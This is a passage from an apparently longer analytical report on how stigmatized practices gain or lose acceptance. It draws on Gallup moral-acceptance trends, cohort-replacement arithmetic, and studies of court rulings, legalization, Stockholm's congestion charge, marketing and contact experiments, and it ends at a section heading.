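Safety was the main objection to IVF in 1978. In the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), the ethicist LeRoy Walters ranked the issues by how often they came up in the ethical literature. Risk to the child came first, the moral status of the embryo second, and unnaturalness ninth. More than a million healthy births have since resolved the concern about risk to the child, and most Americans now give little weight to the idea that IVF is unnatural.

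The argument about embryos has lasted because higher success rates can't settle it. A quarter of Americans would make it illegal to destroy embryos left over from IVF, according to AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024). Only 63% of weekly churchgoers told Gallup that IVF is morally acceptable, compared with 91% of people who seldom or never attend. In February 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under state law. Clinics in the state stopped offering IVF until the legislature protected them from prosecution a few weeks later. Even a practice that four in five people accept can be vulnerable if a determined minority objects to part of it.

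Objections to choosing traits look durable too, but no pollster has asked the same question for long enough to be sure. People outside the United States also object. In a Japanese survey about eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, more than half of respondents accepted using them to avoid hereditary disease, but about 70% rejected using them to produce children with particular looks or abilities (*Public attitudes in Japan toward the reproductive use of gametes*). Muslim students in Malaysia opposed polygenic screening in general by 55% to 20%, according to *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*.

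In 2008, Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act to address one fear about genetic testing. The law bars health insurers from using genetic results to deny coverage or set premiums, and employers from using them to hire or fire. It probably did more to reassure patients than to cause the boom in consumer test kits, because kit sales stayed low for years after it passed. Its effect is hard to test because it applied to the whole country at once, so researchers can't compare states as they did for sports betting.

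The act also left out most of what later worried people. It did not stop police from searching genealogy websites, or protect genetic data from hackers or from being sold when a company went bankrupt. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, which matter most to someone who may develop Huntington's. British insurers may also ask for the result of a Huntington's test when a customer wants more than £500,000 of cover. In 2020, Florida barred life, disability and long-term care insurers from using genetic results. Comparing the uptake of Huntington's testing there with uptake in other states would show how much the fear of losing insurance deters people from being tested.

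## Repeated surveys of many practices

Gambling, online dating and IVF are famous cases partly because they spread, so a forecaster who relied only on them would expect most stigmas to fade. A list that pollsters chose before knowing how each practice would fare is a fairer sample. Gallup has polled Americans on such a list every May since 2001, adding some behaviors later. The list still isn't a random sample, because it consists of behaviors that Americans were arguing about. It leaves out practices whose stigmas faded long ago, such as life insurance and lending at interest.

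### Comparing speeds

The share of Americans who called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, an average of 1.5 percentage points a year. The share who said the same of polygamy rose more slowly, from 7% in 2003 to 23% in 2022, an average of 0.8 points a year.

Percentage points are a poor measure of speed when practices start so far apart. Opinion that moves from near 0% to near 100% often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and fastest in the middle, so the same process yields few points a year at 10% and many at 50%. A rate in log-odds, the measure that the Stockholm group used, corrects for this. If p₁ is the share who accept a practice at the start and p₂ the share at the end, then

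rate = [ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))] / years

The odds of acceptance rose at similar speeds for gay relations and polygamy. For gay relations, the odds went from 40/60, or 0.67, to 71/29, or 2.45, multiplying by 3.7 in 21 years. Their logarithm rose from −0.41 to 0.90, a change of 1.30, or 0.062 a year. For polygamy, the odds went from 7/93 to 23/77, multiplying by 4.0 in 19 years. Their logarithm rose from −2.59 to −1.21, a change of 1.38, or 0.073 a year.

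The polygamy figure is probably a little too high because the survey question changed. Until 2010 it defined polygamy as a husband having more than one wife, and from 2011 as a married person having more than one spouse. Acceptance rose from 7% to 11% in the year of the change. If the new wording caused that whole jump, the rate for the rest of the rise was about 0.046.

The table gives rates from the first reading to the latest, so they include any recent decline. Most of the figures come from Gallup's yearly records and its 2026 results. The Miami Herald's *American Acceptance of Birth Control, Babies Outside Marriage Plummets* adds several readings for 2026. The marijuana and same-sex marriage questions were about the law, not morality. The online dating figures come from Pew, cover only internet users, and end in 2015.

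| Practice | First reading | Peak | Latest | Points a year | Log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online dating a good way to meet people | 44% (2005) | 62% (2015) | 62% (2015) | +1.8 | +0.073 |
| Legal same-sex marriage | 27% (1996) | 71% (2022) | 65% (2026) | +1.3 | +0.054 |
| Polygamy | 7% (2003) | 23% (2022) | 19% (2026) | +0.5 | +0.049 |
| Legal marijuana | 12% (1969) | 70% (2023) | 64% (2025) | +0.9 | +0.046 |
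| Gay or lesbian relations | 40% (2001) | 71% (2022) | 62% (2026) | +0.9 | +0.036 |
| Divorce | 59% (2001) | 81% (2022) | 74% (2026) | +0.6 | +0.027 |
| Suicide | 13% (2001) | 22% (2022) | 21% (2025) | +0.3 | +0.024 |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 45% (2002) | 70% (2022) | 58% (2026) | +0.5 | +0.022 |
| Sex between unmarried adults | 53% (2001) | 76% (2022) | 65% (2026) | +0.5 | +0.020 |
| Research on embryonic stem cells | 52% (2002) | 66% (2018) | 59% (2026) | +0.3 | +0.012 |
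| Abortion | 42% (2001) | 54% (2024) | 49% (2026) | +0.3 | +0.011 |
| Cloning humans | 7% (2001) | 16% (2018) | 9% (2026) | +0.1 | +0.011 |
| Sex between teenagers | 32% (2013) | 46% (2022) | 35% (2026) | +0.2 | +0.010 |
| Pornography | 30% (2011) | 43% (2018) | 31% (2026) | +0.1 | +0.003 |
| Extramarital affairs | 7% (2001) | 12% (2023) | 7% (2026) | 0 | 0 |
| Doctor-assisted suicide | 49% (2001) | 57% (2017) | 49% (2026) | 0 | 0 |
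| Wearing animal fur | 60% (2001) | 64% (2005) | 57% (2026) | −0.1 | −0.005 |
| Cloning animals | 31% (2001) | 40% (2018) | 27% (2026) | −0.2 | −0.008 |
| Gambling | 63% (2003) | 71% (2020) | 57% (2026) | −0.3 | −0.011 |
| Death penalty | 63% (2001) | 71% (2006) | 52% (2026) | −0.4 | −0.018 |
| Medical testing on animals | 65% (2001) | 66% (2005) | 45% (2026) | −0.8 | −0.033 |
| Birth control | 89% (2012) | 92% (2019) | 83% (2026) | −0.4 | −0.036 |
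| Changing one's gender | 46% (2021) | 46% (2021) | 38% (2026) | −1.6 | −0.066 |

The log-odds rate exaggerates small changes near 0% or 100%. Human cloning (7% to 9%) and abortion (42% to 49%) both have a rate of 0.011, although a two-point change is well within polling error. For a practice near 50%, a 7-point margin of sampling error on the change over 25 years equals about 0.011 a year, so rates that close to zero are compatible with no change.

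Of the 20 behaviors on the moral list, six have gained eight points or more since the first reading, four have clearly lost acceptance, and the other ten are within seven points of where they started. In 2022, 11 of the 19 behaviors asked about had gained at least eight points. The proportion of stigmatized practices that become more accepted therefore depends heavily on the year of the count.

### Practices that gained acceptance

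Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, or 0.073 a year in log-odds, one of the fastest sustained rises American pollsters have recorded. The questions were not identical throughout, though, and their position in the questionnaire may have affected the answers. In May 2004, when the question came after others about gay rights, 42% supported legal recognition. Two months later, without those earlier questions, 32% did (Gallup). In 2006, Gallup asked half its sample about "same-sex couples" and half about "homosexuals". Support was 42% and 39% respectively, a difference that chance could explain. These effects are small compared with the 26-year trend, but they are large enough to create or hide several years of change in a short series.

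The series for marijuana is longer, and it shows that support for one practice can grow at different speeds. Support for legalization was 12% in 1969 and 31% in 2000, according to Juneau Empire's *Gallup*. It passed half in 2013 and was 68% in 2022, according to The Marijuana Herald's *Gallup Poll* (2022). In log-odds, support rose by about 0.038 a year until 2000 and 0.071 a year after it, so a projection from the earlier rate would have underestimated the later one by nearly half.

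Acceptance can also stop rising. In 1947, when pollsters first asked Americans about ending an incurable patient's life "by some painless means," 37% supported it. Support rose to 53% in 1973 and 75% in April 1996, but it did not go above 75% between then and 2024, when it was 71% (Gallup).

The rise in acceptance of polygamy is the hardest to explain, because most of the causes that theorists of normalization cite were absent. Gallup's *Moral Acceptance of Polygamy at Record High* (2017) notes that polygamy remained illegal in all 50 states, and that in 2017 Utah's House of Representatives passed a bill to increase the penalties. Americans were no more likely than before to know a polygamist, and no industry was promoting it. One possible cause is television, since the reality show *Sister Wives* began in 2010 and portrayed a polygamous family sympathetically, but the timing proves little.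 Another is that people who came to accept gay relationships on grounds of personal choice found it harder to object to other arrangements between consenting adults. That explanation fits the pattern of support between 2011 and 2017, when 32% of Americans with no religion called polygamy acceptable, compared with 10% of Catholics and 12% of Mormons.

### Practices that stayed unacceptable, or became so

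Acceptance of polygamy and human cloning rose almost identically in Gallup's surveys from 2003 to 2015, with no sign that the two would later diverge. Each roughly doubled over that period, polygamy to 16% and cloning to 15%. In 2015 Gallup listed both among the taboos that were shifting toward acceptance, and The Washington Times (2015) suggested that they could be next in line for change. Acceptance of polygamy later rose to 23%, while acceptance of cloning reached 16% in 2018 and then fell to 8% in 2025, one point above its 2001 level (Gallup).

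Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, so Americans have had no chance to get used to it. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation for low acceptance, because extramarital affairs are as familiar as any practice on the list and are no more accepted, at 7% in 2001 and 8% in 2025. People may also object more to a particular use of cloning than to the technique. In an older Gallup question, 59% favored cloning human organs or body parts for transplants, but only 8% favored cloning intended to result in the birth of a human being.

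The share of Americans who call medical testing on animals morally acceptable had the steadiest decline, from almost two-thirds in 2001 to 45% in 2026. No scandal or change in the law obviously explains this, and the practice was long established and ordinary. Gallup's review of the data to 2025 finds that Republicans in particular became less accepting, which brought them closer to Democrats. The Stockholm group's theory seems to fit this decline but not the trend for fur. Opponents of testing can point to the animals' suffering, an argument that appeals to liberals and conservatives alike. That argument should have reduced support for fur at least as fast, because the animals die for clothing and not for medicine, but acceptance of fur has barely moved in 25 years and has risen among the young.

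Acceptance of the death penalty also fell, from 71% in 2006 to 52% in 2026. That is about 0.04 a year in log-odds, nearly as fast as acceptance of many other things rose.

### The retreat since 2022

In 2022, Gallup found eight behaviors at their highest recorded acceptance: abortion, divorce, having a baby outside marriage, gambling, sex between unmarried adults, sex between teenagers, birth control, and gay or lesbian relations. By 2026, acceptance of at least 18 of the 19 behaviors on the 2022 list was lower than in 2022. The average fall was about seven points.

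Politics may explain some of the decline in acceptance. McEvoy (2025), in *Gallup Poll Results*, reports that support for legal marijuana among Republicans fell from 53% to 40% in one year. The share of Republicans who say it is very important for a couple with a child to be married has risen by 22 points since 2020, to 58% (Gallup). Support for same-sex marriage fell from 71% to 65% between 2023 and 2026, and 37% of Republicans now support it, compared with 87% of Democrats.

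But acceptance of the death penalty fell by three points, when a swing toward conservative views should have raised it, since 76% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats accept it. Acceptance of fur and animal testing fell as well, and Republicans also accept those more often than Democrats do. The pollsters weighted the 2026 sample by party identification but not the 2024 sample. If that change had given Republicans a larger share of the sample, it would have pushed these three figures up. Americans may have become readier to call things wrong in general. Part of the fall also comes from starting in 2022, when several readings were a few points higher than in 2021 and 2023.

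The declines also happened at different times. Acceptance of gay relations fell from 71% to 64% in one year and then hardly changed for three, so the drop is probably real. Acceptance of having a baby outside marriage was still 67% in 2025 and fell nine points by 2026, but the next poll may partly reverse that drop. In 2025, Gallup declined to say whether the leveling off was temporary.

Marijuana use did not fall along with support for legalization. *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 17% of adults said they smoked marijuana in August 2026. That matched the record and was more than double the 7% in the first survey that asked, according to *More Americans Are Smoking Marijuana Now Than Ever Before* (Angell, 2026). Pollsters also report different levels of support for legalization. A list kept by the advocacy group NORML includes an April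 2026 YouGov poll in which 59% supported legal use and a May 2026 Pew survey in which 88% thought marijuana should be legal for medical or recreational purposes.

### Replacement or changed minds

Public opinion can shift without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger ones reach adulthood with different views. This process, called cohort replacement, is slow and rarely reverses. People who have changed their minds once may do so again, so a forecaster needs to know whether a trend came from cohort replacement or from people changing their minds.

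Suppose pollsters ask all 1,000 adults in an imaginary town whether tattoos are morally acceptable, in 2000 and again in 2020. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in the oldest group dies between the two polls and nobody else does.

| Year of birth | Adults in 2000 | Accept in 2000 | Adults in 2020 | Accept in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1940 | 300 | 20% | 0 | – |
| 1940–1961 | 400 | 40% | 400 | 55% |
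| 1962–1982 | 300 | 60% | 300 | 70% |
| 1983–2002 | 0 | – | 300 | 80% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 40% | 1,000 | 67% |

Acceptance rose by 27 points. If the two surviving groups had stayed at their 2000 levels, adding the newcomers would have brought acceptance to 160 + 180 + 240 = 580 people, or 58%, so replacement accounts for 18 points. The other nine points come from 90 people who changed their minds, 60 of them born between 1940 and 1961 and 30 born later. Pollsters can make this calculation without interviewing the same people twice, as long as they ask respondents when they were born.

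This calculation can be done roughly for gay relations. In 2026, 81% of adults under 35 accepted them, compared with 48% of those 55 and over, a gap of 33 points (Gallup). An adult life lasts about 60 years, so about one adult in 60 is replaced each year. If the gap had always been this wide, replacement would have added 33/60 of a point a year, or about 12 points between 2001 and 2022. Acceptance rose by 31 points over that period, so most of the change must have come from people who changed their minds. The estimate is crude because the people who die are mostly well over 55 and probably less accepting than that group as a whole, but doubling the 12 points would still leave a quarter of the rise unexplained.

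Generational replacement still raises acceptance of gay relations, so it can't explain the retreat there. For some other behaviors, it has started to lower acceptance. Young adults have recently become less accepting of pornography than the middle-aged, and in 2025 they were the age group least accepting of affairs (Gallup). Gallup's *Adultery, Cloning Still Seen as Most Immoral Behaviors* (2025) found that a majority of older adults accepted medical testing on animals, but a smaller share of young adults did. Young adults are still far more accepting of polygamy. Among those under 35, 31% accept it, compared with 10% of those 55 and over, according to Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues* (2025).

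Panel studies, which interview the same people several times, directly test whether people change their minds. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used three rounds of interviews from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. If people really change their minds, someone who answered "wrong" and then "acceptable" should be more likely to answer "acceptable" in the third interview than someone who gave those answers in the reverse order. If people have settled views and merely waver when answering, the two should be equally likely to answer "acceptable". On most questions, the answers looked more like wavering around a settled view. Lasting change was more common on a few prominent public issues, including gay rights.

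That finding is a reason to expect most moral opinions to change only as fast as younger generations replace older ones, with gay rights as an exception. It is unclear whether this holds for new practices, though. Most of the survey's questions covered issues Americans had heard debated for years, and people may change their minds more easily about something they have only recently encountered. Young adults, for example, turned against legal sports betting within three years, far too quickly for generational replacement to be the cause.

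## Experiments on law, marketing and exposure

Most moral opinions change slowly, so when many people change their minds within a few years, something must have prompted them. The case histories suggest three possible causes: a change in the law, promotion by companies, and exposure, meaning people's own experience of a practice or of those who take part in it. These tend to happen together, so their effects are hard to separate. Home DNA kits, for example, became cheaper, more heavily advertised and easier to sell legally within the same few years. Surveys taken at a single moment don't separate the causes either. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) raise this problem with research on why support grew.

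In a randomized experiment, chance decides who reads, sees or does something, so the groups are alike on average in every other respect. Researchers can't randomly assign laws to countries, so to study laws they mostly compare opinion just before and after a change, or compare places that changed their laws at different times.

### Court rulings

Before the US Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015, Tankard and Paluck gave more than 1,600 people an article about the pending case, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. One version reported that experts thought a ruling in favor was very likely, and the other that it was very unlikely. People who read that it was likely thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and supported it more themselves.

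The researchers also surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the real ruling. After the ruling, people thought other Americans had become more supportive of gay marriage, but their own opinions did not reliably change (Tankard and Paluck, 2017, *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*). Tankard's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, is that people's opinions are tied to their other views, such as religious ones, which keep them from changing.

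The shift in perceptions occurred among both liberals and conservatives. *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of the research team, describes the shift as twice the size of the previous 15 years' growth in personal support. The comparison can hardly be in percentage points, because support had grown by more than 20 points over that time and a jump of more than 40 points in a few weeks is implausible.

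The experiment shows that a signal from a court can change opinions, at least for the few minutes between reading an article and answering questions. The study of the real ruling is more realistic but has no comparison group, since nearly everyone heard the news at once. People also saw how others reacted, including the many Facebook users who put a rainbow filter over their profile pictures, so perceptions may have changed because of that reaction and not because of the court.

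A later ruling helps to tell these apart. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, against the majority view. Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, surveyed Americans before a draft of the decision leaked, after the leak, and after the official ruling. They re-interviewed one panel and also surveyed a larger sample, to check each set of results against the other. Between the leak and the ruling, people's estimate of public support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 points in the panel and 2.0 in the larger sample. It should have fallen if people simply took the court's word for what was normal.

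Clark and colleagues attribute this to news coverage and social media posts about polls showing that most Americans opposed the decision. They first asked about perceived support after the leak, so they could not measure how much perceptions had already changed. Personal opinion on whether abortion should be legal did not change in the panel, and moved 2.6 points away from the ruling in the larger sample. The court had some influence on the narrower legal question of whether to overturn the 1973 precedent. Support for overturning it rose after the leak by 3.0 points in the panel and 6.4 in the larger sample, mostly because Republicans moved toward the court's view. The court's perceived legitimacy changed more, falling by about 11 points among Democrats.

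The rulings suggest that a court can change people's beliefs about what others think more easily than their own opinions, and that it can't control the direction of the change. This fits Kuran's account of hidden opinion better than the simpler idea that the law makes a practice respectable. If a ruling reveals that many people already approve, those who were keeping quiet can speak up, but if most people reject the ruling, it reveals their disapproval.

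### Legalization in stages

Same-sex marriage became legal in American states at different times from 2004 onward, which lets researchers compare them. Ofosu, Hehman and colleagues used 949,664 responses collected between 2005 and 2016 by Project Implicit, a website that measures visitors' biases. They looked at explicit bias, meaning how warmly people said they felt toward gay people, and implicit bias, which the site infers from how quickly people pair words and images. Both were falling or stable before legalization. After a state legalized same-sex marriage, bias fell at about twice its previous rate, according to McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019).

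In the 15 states that had not legalized same-sex marriage themselves, antigay bias had also been falling, but it rose after the Supreme Court imposed legalization in 2015. Hehman told Sloat, in *Same-Sex Marriage Legalization Actually Changed Americans' Level of Bias*, that people there may have felt the ruling did not reflect the local will. He suspected that the increase had since leveled out or reversed, but the data end in 2016, so they can't show whether it did.

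The faster decline in the other states is weaker evidence than it looks. Visitors to Project Implicit choose to take the test, although the researchers repeated the analysis with 10,870 people from a national election survey. Legislatures also tend to act when about half the public approves, which is when an S-shaped curve of acceptance would be steepest anyway. Hehman says the effect may run in both directions.

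Aksoy, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Do Laws Shape Attitudes?*, dealt with this problem more thoroughly. They used surveys from 2002 to 2016 that asked more than 325,000 people in 32 European countries the same question, whether gay people should be free to live as they choose. They analyzed the answers with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose agreement rises from 70% to 80% in a country that recognizes same-sex couples, and from 50% to 56% over the same years in one that doesn't. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two increases, which is four points. This calculation removes the 20-point gap at the start and any trend the two countries share.

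Legal recognition raised agreement by an estimated 3.6 points, a little over a third of the ten-point rise across Europe in those years. The increase appeared only after countries had changed their laws. Attitudes to immigrants showed no matching change, as they should have if the countries were just becoming more tolerant in general. At the pace at which Americans came to accept gay relations, a 3.6-point rise would take roughly three years.

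Aksoy and colleagues also made a cruder comparison between countries with and without legal recognition, and got effects three to ten times larger. Most of the difference between permissive and restrictive countries therefore seems to have existed before the law. Estimating the effect of legalization from how much people in liberal countries approve of what is legal there would overstate it by about the same factor.

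Even the better method can mislead when places adopt a law at different times, because the usual calculation partly compares late adopters with early ones, whose opinions may still be responding to their own law. In bad cases the estimate can have the wrong sign. In *A review of the effects of legal access to same-sex marriage* (2024), Badgett, Carpenter and colleagues note that most of this research came before econometricians had worked out the problem, but they still conclude that legal marriage generally improved attitudes. Some of their evidence does not rely on polls. Hate crimes motivated by sexual orientation and Google searches for anti-gay slurs both fell after states legalized same-sex marriage, and the hate crime result held up under the newer methods.

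The evidence on backlash is mixed. Some of the studies that Badgett and colleagues reviewed found a backlash where judges had imposed the change, and others found none. After a state began to allow same-sex marriages, newspapers printed more coverage on both sides, but anti-gay coverage increased more. *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges* (Turnbull-Dugarte, 2020) found that attitudes to homosexuality worsened in Israel after news of the American ruling, which had no legal force there.

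### Stockholm's congestion charge

Changes of opinion after legalization are usually a few points. Stockholm had a much larger one when it began charging drivers to enter the city center. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, analyzed six surveys, each of 1,600 to about 3,000 people, that asked how respondents would vote in a referendum on the charge. The figures exclude people who didn't know:

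| | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would vote yes | 43% | 34% | 53% | 65% | 67% | 68% |

Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce a congestion charge, but the Green Party demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. Opponents insisted on a referendum, which they were confident of winning, and the city scheduled it for after the trial. When the trial started in January 2006, traffic into the center fell by about 22% and congestion by 30% to 50%, and that September 53% voted to keep the charge. All the main parties later accepted it. In log-odds, support rose by about 0.24 a year between 2005 and 2011, roughly four times the rate for acceptance of gay relations in America up to 2022. Measured from 2004, before support dipped, it rose by 0.15 a year.

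Eliasson found that only a small part of the change in support came from people seeing that the charge worked. Belief in the charge's benefits rose a little when it started and had fallen back to about its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Support more than tripled even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion. Self-interest doesn't explain the rise either. Support went from 15% to 53% among drivers who paid often, and followed the same path among people without a car.

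Eliasson offers several other interpretations without choosing firmly between them. People mind losses more than they value equal gains. Before the trial the charge itself was the loss, but afterward abolishing it would have meant losing the clearer roads. Many had also feared chaos that never came. Finally, voters with no settled view of a new policy tend to borrow one from a familiar issue, and they had come to associate the charge less with taxes and more with the environment, as campaigners had encouraged them to do.

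Respondents did not notice how much their views had changed. Between 2005 and 2006 the share of all respondents intending to vote yes rose by 19 points, but in 2007 only 13% recalled becoming more positive during 2006. Asking people in surveys whether they have changed their minds will therefore miss much of the change.

Stockholm's congestion charge is limited evidence. It was tried in one city with no control group, and the law and people's experience of it began on the same day, so no analysis can fully separate their effects. Eliasson does compare Stockholm with Helsinki and Lyon, where attitudes on related matters such as the environment were similar and views of congestion charges resembled Stockholm's before the trial. The main difference was that Stockholm had lived with a charge. The case also involved opposition to a policy rather than shame about a practice, and nobody looked down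 on drivers who paid.

New York, which began charging drivers in January 2025, offers a rough check. In a Siena poll the month before, 29% supported the charge and 51% opposed it (Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines* (2025)). After the charge started, a poll from the Partnership for New York City, a business group, found almost no change statewide, with 27% in support and 47% opposed. But 59% of voters in the same poll said President Trump should let it continue, so some were already willing to keep a policy they didn't support. By May, support in the Siena poll was 39% and opposition 41% (Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025)). If we leave out the undecided, as Eliasson did, support rose from 36% to 49% in five months.

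Transport planners call the dip in support before a charge starts the "Valley of Political Death", because many plans end there. Edinburgh's voters, for example, rejected a charge in 2005 without having tried it. This is a reason to be careful with the pattern, since only cities that went ahead can show a recovery, and they may have gone ahead because their voters were more persuadable.

### Marketing

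Companies have spent heavily to make their products respectable, but few experiments test whether this works. Humphreys and Latour (2014), in *Framing the Game*, studied the effect of calling online betting "gaming" or "gambling". They first analyzed how the *New York Times*, *USA Today* and the *Wall Street Journal* had written about it over about three decades. Diebold reported in the *Daily Northwestern* that "gambling" appeared more in stories about crime and "gaming" more in stories about entertainment. After the press abruptly changed how it presented online betting, consumers' judgments changed.

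That order of events is suggestive but could have other causes, so the researchers then ran experiments using the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can using two keys. If people are quicker when online betting shares a key with words about wrongdoing than with words about respectable things, the researchers infer that they associate it with wrongdoing. Changing how online betting was described altered these associations and, through them, people's judgments of whether it was acceptable. People who already bet preferred the established description, while those who didn't responded better to the new, more respectable one.

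This result is encouraging for a company that wants wider approval, because non-users are the people it needs to persuade. But it does not show that the industry changed public opinion. An association formed in a laboratory may fade within hours, and outside the laboratory people also hear from critics, some of whom accuse casino companies of using "gaming" to mislead. The American industry has used the softer word for decades, yet approval of gambling has fallen sharply since 2022.

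The best-known marketing experiment on stigma is the psychologist Mason Haire's 1950 study of why some American women disliked instant coffee. When he asked them directly, they mostly said that they didn't like the flavor. He then wrote two shopping lists that were identical except that one had Nescafé instant coffee and the other Maxwell House ground coffee. He showed each list to about 50 women and asked them to describe the person who had written it. Of those who saw the instant coffee, 48% described the shopper as lazy, compared with 4% of those who saw the ground coffee. About one in six called the Nescafé buyer a poor wife, while nobody said this about the Maxwell House buyer.

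With groups of 50, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 15 points, so it is very unlikely to explain the 44-point difference. The study also suggests that objections about performance can be hard to separate from objections of principle. The women complained about the taste, which a better product could fix, but many of them apparently thought that a good housewife should not take the shortcut at all. People now make similar judgments of colleagues who use AI at work.

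Frederick Webster and Frederick von Pechmann repeated the experiment in 1970 and no longer found that people thought worse of the instant-coffee buyer. The stigma had therefore faded within 20 years, about as long as writers usually say online dating took to become accepted. The cause is unclear, because manufacturers advertised heavily in those decades, but millions of people also got used to instant coffee and many more married women took paid jobs. Haire randomized which list people saw, which shows that the stigma existed in 1950. Neither he nor the later researchers randomized who saw the advertisements, so the two studies can't show whether marketing caused the decline.

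### Contact and exposure

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice under the right conditions, such as when the groups meet as equals and work toward a common goal. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies and found that people with more contact tended to be less prejudiced, with an average correlation of about −0.21. As with the surveys on online dating, some of that correlation may reflect selection, since tolerant people are more likely to seek out contact.

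In 2019 Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed the evidence again, counting only the 27 studies that had assigned contact at random and measured prejudice at least a day later. Contact still typically reduced prejudice in these studies, so selection isn't the whole explanation. But the effects were substantially weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice, and none of the studies examined those prejudices among adults over 25. Researchers also hadn't tested Allport's conditions systematically. Paluck and her colleagues thought these gaps had to be filled before anyone used the contact hypothesis to guide policy.

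Aksoy and colleagues describe a randomized experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which residents of South Florida had a brief conversation that asked them to take someone else's perspective. Their prejudice against transgender people fell and was still lower three months later. Most experiments on attitudes follow participants for a much shorter time.

All of this evidence concerns prejudice against people. It applies fairly directly to the stigma on people who use dating apps, since a skeptic can meet a couple who found each other on one. It is much weaker evidence on whether familiarity makes a technology acceptable. In polls, Americans became more afraid of driverless cars in the early 2020s, as more of the cars appeared on public roads.

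The effect of exposure can also depend on how many people adopt a new practice. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) asked how large a minority has to be to overturn what everyone else does. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both partners typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. They saw only their own partner's answer. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

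In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other participants were using it. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

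The study's model explains why the change is so abrupt. Suppose each person remembers the last 12 rounds and uses whichever name most of their partners used in those rounds. If 15% of the group are confederates, the chance that at least seven of the 12 partners used the new name is about 1 in 1,500. At 25% it is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes the next switch more likely, so at 25% the new name can spread through the group, while at 15% the few people who switch go back to the old name.

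The experiment is good evidence that conventions can tip, but it is a poor guide to when a particular stigma will. The researchers expressly deny that the 25% figure is a law of social change, though people often quote it as one. Their participants had no attachment to the old name and lost money by failing to match, whereas people who disapprove of a practice on moral grounds lose nothing by continuing to disapprove. The researchers calculated that a bias toward the established convention would raise the tipping point only slightly, but this was a simulation. The confederates also never wavered, whereas most people who tell a pollster that they find something acceptable are not campaigning for it. Acceptance of polygamy, for example, came close to 25% and then slipped back.

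### Can anyone bring a stigma back?

Some researchers have argued that normalization goes in only one direction. One experiment tested this idea with Vox, a radical-right party that many voters consider unacceptable, although it is the third largest in Spain's Congress. In the summer of 2024, researchers randomly divided 5,526 Spanish adults into four groups. Each of three groups read a short text reporting that either ordinary citizens, the media or politicians considered the party unacceptable, and the fourth read a neutral text. All participants then rated how acceptable Vox was, how others saw it, and how likely they and others would be to sanction its supporters.

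None of the three texts increased the stigma. The one about ordinary citizens reduced it, mainly among left-wing respondents. That text may also have been the least believable, since people already have a fair idea of what those around them think. The researchers suggested that once voters have learned how many others share their views, it is hard to make them unlearn it.

That is plausible for opinions that people had been hiding, but a paragraph in a survey only weakly imitates how stigma forms. The texts contained no new facts about the party and no accurate figures on what other people thought. Stigmas do return outside experiments. Americans have become less accepting of gambling and of medical testing on animals, and cigarette smoking lost its respectability after evidence showed that it kills. In each case opponents argued that the practice caused harm, and the Spanish texts contained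 no such argument.

Governments may also be able to reduce acceptance through laws. Aksoy and colleagues cite research by Kenny and Patel, who used surveys from 1989 to 2016 and found that when countries made homosexuality illegal, people became less willing to have a gay neighbor and less likely to call homosexuality justifiable. Hehman likewise thinks that laws against a group could increase bias against it.

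### Which driver has the best evidence

Law has the strongest causal evidence of the three. Researchers have used comparison groups in dozens of countries to measure its effect on acceptance of a formerly stigmatized practice, and they usually find a small improvement. Legal recognition adds a few points, which is not enough to take a practice from being accepted by a quarter of people to being accepted by most. Where a law is ahead of local opinion, it may have no effect or lower acceptance for a while.

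Exposure has the second-strongest evidence of the three. It would rank first on randomization alone, because the contact experiments are the most rigorous work on any of them. But those experiments concern prejudice against groups, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to practices. The Stockholm case suggests that living with something can change opinion much more than a law usually does, but the effects of the law and the experience can't be separated there.

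Marketing ranks well behind law and exposure. The experiments show that a label can change what people associate with betting, and that a product can make its buyer look lazy. But the effect of a real campaign on what the public thinks of a practice has hardly been tested. Companies already advertise in some cities and not in others to measure the effect on sales, so they would only have to poll people in both groups of cities about whether they approve of the practice.

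## Turning past cases into a forecast

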